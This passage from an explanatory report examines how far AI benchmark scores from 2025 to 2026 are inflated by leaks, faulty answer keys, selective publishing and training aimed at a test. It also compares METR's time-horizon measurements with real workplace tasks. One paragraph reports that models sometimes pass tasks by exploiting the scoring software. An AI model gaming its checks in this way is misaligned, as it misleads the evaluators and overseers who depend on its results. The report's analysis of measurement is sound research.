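| Best reported score | 80.3% | 80.3% |

The best model must have passed at least 26 tasks that the reviewers thought unfair. This is a good reason to look for leaks, but it doesn't prove that there were any. OpenAI's earlier search for leaks had found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete repair. A model could also guess the name a test expects by following the naming conventions of the surrounding code, and some tasks may be fairer than the reviewers thought.

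FrontierMath had even more errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. These included 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4. If the answer key was wrong on all 19, a model that gave only correct answers could have scored at most 62% on the old version of that tier.

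Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the update raised scores and left the ranking of models much the same. Some of the rise on Tier 4, from 31.3% at the end of 2025 to GPT-6 Astra's 97.6%, therefore came from correcting the test. If the faulty problems were of typical difficulty, the 2025 score would have been about 50% on a corrected version. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so outsiders can't rule out that this helped its models.

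In July 2025, the research non-profit FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Even if the whole exam had that error rate, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 71%, far above the best score of 38.3% at the end of that year. The errors made the exam a less accurate measure, but they weren't yet the main limit on scores.

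### Picking the best of 27 versions

On Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two models' answers without knowing which models wrote them. A statistical model then turns the votes into ratings, on a scale where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million of these contests and found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Choosing the highest of several uncertain scores favours lucky models. To show this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

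Each of those scores had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If 27 identical models were tested with the same margin, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. If the versions differed in quality, picking the highest score would bring a larger gain, but some of that gain would be real. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but their paper gives inconsistent results, with about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

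Companies also receive the questions that Arena's users put to their models, and can train on them. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The extra training did little for other tasks. The lead researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies, and disclose this. Arena has no human baseline, so its faults can't make a model falsely appear to have passed human performance, but the experiment shows how much a developer can gain by training for one test.

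### Claude Opus 5 and the Witness puzzles

Training aimed at a test is harder to detect than a leak, because a developer needs only similar practice material. This suspicion arose in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times GPT-5.6 Sol's record of 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the games' format became public. The company could have paid people to label good moves in similar games, then used reinforcement learning to reward exploring and correcting mistakes. Anthropic has not explained the gain.

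Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his own private set of interactive puzzles. The model scored 43.4, a statistical tie with two other models, and its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common rules, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but it scored lower than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought one would expect this pattern from training on one type of game.

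ARC Prize attributes the jump to better reasoning. Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level. It also translated some tasks into algebra, which the testers had not seen a model do. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied to Ning that a single weak result could be an isolated case. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some of the ARC games, though it scored far lower overall.

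Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across all of Witness, but by much less. Both sides therefore agree that the model got better at unfamiliar puzzles, but not on how much. The Decoder reports no evidence that Anthropic trained on the actual test games. A model that has practised inferring the rules of games has learned a real skill, but its ARC-AGI-3 score will then overstate its progress on other tasks. The same doubt applies to GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% in September, because OpenAI had even more time to prepare.

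### How much of the rise these faults can explain

On the best-known language benchmarks since 2019, the top score rose by about 1 to 3 points a month before reaching the human baseline. A boost of 8 points, the largest in the GSM1k study, would make a model pass the baseline roughly two to eight months earlier. Many of the scores that passed the baseline did so by less than a point, so a leak could easily have changed the dates. But only a far larger boost could explain the gains of 42 points on GPQA Diamond or 60 points on OSWorld.

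Problems without published solutions provide a stronger check. In the First Proof project, mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they have solved but never published. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the project's second round, in which thirty expert referees graded proofs by four AI systems without knowing who had written them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one proof received a passing grade. The count is generous because it pools four systems' attempts, but none of the systems could have memorised the proofs.

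Using problems that nobody has solved gives further protection against leaked answers, although it can be hard to know whether a solution already exists. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but the model had found existing solutions in published papers. Companies also tend to announce their successes without disclosing how many problems they tried.

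Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose the problems for the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős in advance. He picked those he considered most interesting and difficult, which gave 68 statements for a model to prove or disprove. All were unsolved in August 2026. The model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step. This removes the risk of a faulty answer key, except for possible errors people or AI made when translating the problems into Lean.

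Each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems and that four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. This small difference was probably not luck, because Astra solved those two problems in all ten of its attempts at them, counting later runs outside the benchmark. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, it solved three more, at a total cost of over $220,000.

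The five solutions show that a leading model can solve important problems whose answers nobody could have leaked, though it still fails on most of them. Astra's 3% on the Erdős problems doesn't show that its 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 was inflated, because every Tier 4 problem had a known answer, while mathematicians had tried and failed for years to solve the Erdős problems. Writing a proof in Lean can also add a huge amount of work. OpenAI's proof about another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

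Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. Future models may be trained on these solutions, so Epoch AI suggests comparing models only on the problems that were still open when their training data ended.

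## Test scores compared with real work, 2025 to 2026

Even a benchmark with sound questions and no leaks covers only the tasks its designers chose. An AI system can beat a human baseline on one-minute questions and still be unable to finish a week-long project. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) replaced "above human" and "below human" with a measure based on human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

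METR also used working time to put three very different sets of tasks on one scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR did this by assuming that a task that takes a person an hour is harder than one that takes a minute.

### How human working time becomes a score

The first version had 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, 97 are software tasks that take about a minute to 30 hours, and seven are AI research problems that take at least eight hours. METR paid skilled people to attempt the longer tasks and timed their work. A task's length is the average time of the people who succeeded.

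AI agents then try the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* applies the same method to a larger set of tasks. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

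The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first time-horizon estimates for that model, 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two points set k at about 0.585, and the formula gives the rest of the curve.

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
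| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

A horizon of nearly five hours refers to the time people take to do the tasks, not the time the model spends on them. It does not mean that the model can do everything a person does in five hours.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar, because a model that succeeds half the time on the hardest available tasks still has much room to improve before it reaches 80% or 95%. The table supports him, since the 95% horizon is about two minutes. However, the 95% estimate is the least trustworthy part of the curve, because a few faulty tasks are enough to keep any model below that level. How much reliability matters also depends on how easily results can be checked. A programmer who can test a result in a minute may be happy with a tool that fails half the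 time, but a hospital would not be.

### From three and a half minutes to a working week

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on 228 tasks. The table adds two later results, for Claude Opus 4.6 and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
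| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

In March 2026, METR corrected its modelling, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. The last January figures are therefore somewhat high, but the error is small compared with the width of the intervals.

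Over the period from 2019, the horizon doubled every 196 days, or about seven months, which multiplies it by 3.6 a year. METR's figure for the period since 2024 is 89 days, which would multiply it by 17 a year. The rate depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones, though the models were mostly the same. The new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

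Some of the apparent speed-up may also come from the time-horizon scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated from the data how much harder tasks become for AI as they take people longer. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models crossed that range between GPT-4 in 2023 and the first reasoning models in late 2024, so a trend that begins in early 2024 probably looks steeper than the underlying progress. This effect can't explain the continued rise since then, which is in the range where Fithian finds the relation close to linear.

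The main problem at the top of the range is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those; the other 26 times are estimates. To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model mostly fails, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so the interval for its horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's David Rein warned people about the noise, and concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact.

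Cheating also makes the results uncertain, because a model sometimes passes a task by exploiting the scoring software. Testers can count such an attempt as a failure, count it as a success or exclude it, and these choices give very different time horizons near the top of the test's range. METR's June 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on this choice, and METR did not consider them robust.

METR extended the test in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on skills that matter for AI research. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a week is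 40 hours, the horizon has grown nearly 700-fold since GPT-4, or one doubling every four and a half months. But most of the human times in the new set are also estimates, so the "working week" is partly a judgement about how long people would have taken.

### The people METR timed and the tasks it gave them

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI can replace knowledge workers. Much of his case concerns the engineers who attempted the tasks. For the 97 mid-length tasks, METR used 286 successful attempts, about three per task. It recruited the engineers mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so a slow worker earned more.

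METR also paid bonuses for speed, which weakens the complaint that hourly pay encouraged people to work slowly. The fastest person on a task received a bonus equal to the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people took on it. At $100 an hour, the bonus for a task that took two hours on average would be $200, twice what someone would earn by working an extra hour.

The small, selected group of people METR timed is a weakness, but it affects the horizons much more than the trend. If they had all taken twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, and the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by rerunning METR's analysis with uncertain human times. An error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.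 The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

METR's averages also leave out people who gave up or failed. According to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, people had an eight-hour limit, while AI agents had none. When most people give up on a task, the times of the few who succeed understate its difficulty. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises the models' horizons by 28–47%, so leaving them out makes AI look worse. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, their short times would make recent models' horizons too low, which could change the trend.

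Leaked answers, by contrast, raise scores. Witkin matched 35 of the 46 groups of related mid-length tasks to METR's notes on contamination. Solutions were public for 11 of the 35, and the tasks themselves were public for another 10. METR's data don't show how much this raised success rates. On the curve for Opus 4.5, a boost of 8 percentage points, the largest found on grade-school arithmetic, would lengthen the 50% horizon by about 70%, equivalent to about three months of progress at the recent pace.

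Witkin's strongest point, which METR made before he did, is that the tasks are less messy than real work. Software must be able to score each task, which rules out most work that calls for a value judgement. The agent doesn't have to deal with other agents or people, and its environment doesn't change while it works. Few tasks limit its resources or punish a single mistake. METR's researchers scored the tasks on 16 such features of "messiness", and no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

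METR also found in its original paper that success rose at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves of its tasks. If that continues, scores on tidy tasks show how fast models are improving but overstate how capable they are. Even the messier tasks were quite tidy compared with office work, because software had to be able to score them. A programmer at work may have to find out what a colleague meant, discover halfway through that the goal has changed, and then persuade a reviewer that the result is good.

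### Tasks that need judgement

The November tests include some work of this kind. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its staff then judged. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI models are improving at evaluation design. METR rated the best recent work, including designs by Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". Nobody can calculate a doubling time from so few tasks and four or five verbal grades. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

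Reinforcement learning needs an automatic checker, so developers can train most effectively on the kinds of task that are easiest to put in a test. OpenAI and Anthropic are also competing for the longest time horizon on this particular test, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

METR has also compared people and AI agents on an open research problem with a clear measure of success. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and in two years they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR estimated the human cost of each further 1% improvement. Estimates from two leading contributors and an AI model were all about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, with most of the hours spent on ideas that fail.

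METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when checked, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR defines a model's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the model and a person achieve the same improvement, and its estimates ranged from zero to $3,300. The AI is the cheaper researcher only below that budget. The cost of human work is very uncertain, and stronger models have come out since. The models struggled even though the goal was clear and scored automatically, because the easy improvements had already been made and they had few original ideas about what to try next.

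### Experiments on people at work

Time horizons measure AI working alone, but most people use AI as a helper. METR tested this kind of use in a randomised trial in 2025. Sixteen developers, who had worked on their own large open-source projects for an average of five years, listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* compares this result with the steep rise in time horizons over the same years.

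The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown could have been slight. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Their mistake is a good reason to distrust surveys in which staff estimate how much AI speeds them up, including the polls at Anthropic.

The trial tested early-2025 tools on people who knew their code extremely well, which put AI at a disadvantage. An expert who already knows which line to change gains little from a tool that first has to read the whole project, and loses time correcting its mistakes. METR's contractors started their tasks without such knowledge, so the same model can compare well with their times and still not help someone who knows the code.

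METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. The method was also becoming unreliable, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had left out some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those are probably the tasks on which AI helps most, so the study likely understates the benefit.

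METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) discusses other approaches, such as automated analysis of the records that coding agents leave behind. Another approach is to compare two AI models instead of comparing AI with no AI. In a pilot described in METR's *Notas de investigación*, METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same training program run faster. Nobody has to give up AI in this design, but it can only measure how much better one model is than another.

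Maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). Their reasons included poor code quality and disregard for the project's conventions. If the same share of Opus 4.5's passing work on METR's tasks were unacceptable, its success rate on 27-minute tasks would drop from 80% to 40%. A rejected change can still be useful, because a developer could often fix such problems with another round of comments, but that takes someone's time.

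In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues found a similar division. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol ended much the same way. Two projects are a very small sample, but they suggest that the models were weak at the research itself rather than at programming, which most time-horizon tasks test.

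The gap between activity and results is largest across software as a whole. In work that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

A gap of this kind can appear even if all the extra code is good. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work on a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while planning, review and testing take as long as before. A release then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of the original time, so a team can make 30% more releases. To gain much more, the team has to speed up the other parts. This does not explain why downloads stayed flat. Perhaps the additional software was less useful, or users had no extra time for new programs.

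### Minutes of work at OpenAI and Google

In September 2026, OpenAI published AI success rates on the company's own research tasks, by task length and month, from January to July. Google DeepMind released a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon, covering a single period. OpenAI updated its figures in November with a longer series and a revised method. From these data, Naam calculated 80% time horizons for real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

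Naam's figure of 16 minutes is higher than OpenAI's because he adjusted it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools that the AI used. OpenAI acknowledged a gap in November, when it reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the tidier tasks in METR's original set. Help Net Security reported from the September data that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention.

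Naam finds that benchmark scores predict 80% horizons 33 times his figure for OpenAI and 41 times his figure for Google, which implies predictions of about 8.8 hours and 6.2 hours. These values come from a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from METR measurements. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam uses is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times his figure for OpenAI and 27 times his figure for Google, but Claude Mythos Preview is an older model, so the gap for the newest models is probably larger.

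Much of the gap may arise because the figures use different people's working times. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. If the companies' figures are based on their own experts' times, dividing by ten reduces the gaps to factors of 3.3 and 4.1. Ten is the upper end of the estimate, so the remaining gaps could easily be larger. This adjustment also doesn't make AI any more useful to those companies, whose staff are the experts it would have to replace.

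### A constant gap or a widening one

People who expect rapid progress can reply that benchmarks overstate current horizons on real tasks but show the right growth rate. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons on real tasks also double every four months, they will reach today's benchmark level in about 20 months. Even the hundredfold gap that Naam finds between real work and the original AI 2027 scenario would take only a little over two years to close.

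Naam accepts the arithmetic but says that the gap is growing. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario implies. Slower growth makes a large difference over a few years. The last two columns below start from Naam's 16 minutes and show real horizons if they double every four months or only every eight.

| Months from now | Benchmark-based horizon | Real tasks, doubling every 4 months | Real tasks, doubling every 8 months |
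| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8.8 hours | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 12 | 70 hours | 2.1 hours | 45 minutes |
| 20 | 280 hours | 8.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 40 | 9,000 hours | 270 hours | 8.5 hours |

At the slower pace, performance on real tasks would take 40 months to reach today's benchmark level, and by then the gap between benchmark and real-task performance would have grown from 33-fold to more than a thousandfold.

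Faisal reports Naam's estimate that the gap has roughly tripled since June, but four or five months is too short a period to establish a trend. At one doubling every four months, the benchmark-based figure would only slightly more than double in that time, which doesn't explain a threefold change. The larger change could come from the steeper AI 2027 curve or from the jump in scores when GPT-6 Astra arrived. Companies may also need some months to learn how to use a new model, in which case the gap would widen after each big release and then narrow again.

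The companies' tasks also change as models improve. Users give a better model vaguer and more ambitious work, even when the expected time is the same, so the success rate on "30-minute tasks" can stay flat while the model improves. To remove this effect, an adjustment for ambiguous requests would have to be redone every month. The opposite bias is also possible, since people may give AI only the tasks they expect it to handle.

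A company could settle much of this by saving a few hundred real requests from one month and running every later model on them. The staff who made the requests would judge the results without knowing which model produced them, and a sample of staff would do some of the tasks to provide human times. If success on the saved tasks rose as fast as METR's trend while success on each month's new tasks stayed flat, the gap would be widening because people were asking more of the models. If success on the saved tasks also stayed flat, Naam would be right that benchmark gains were not carrying over to real work.

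Separating a trend from the effect of a single release would take at least a year of results from more than one company. OpenAI's monthly series comes closest so far. Google has published results for one period, and Naam criticises Anthropic for releasing nothing of similar detail. Anthropic's figures would be especially useful because METR's finding that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled relies on well-specified tests, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes.
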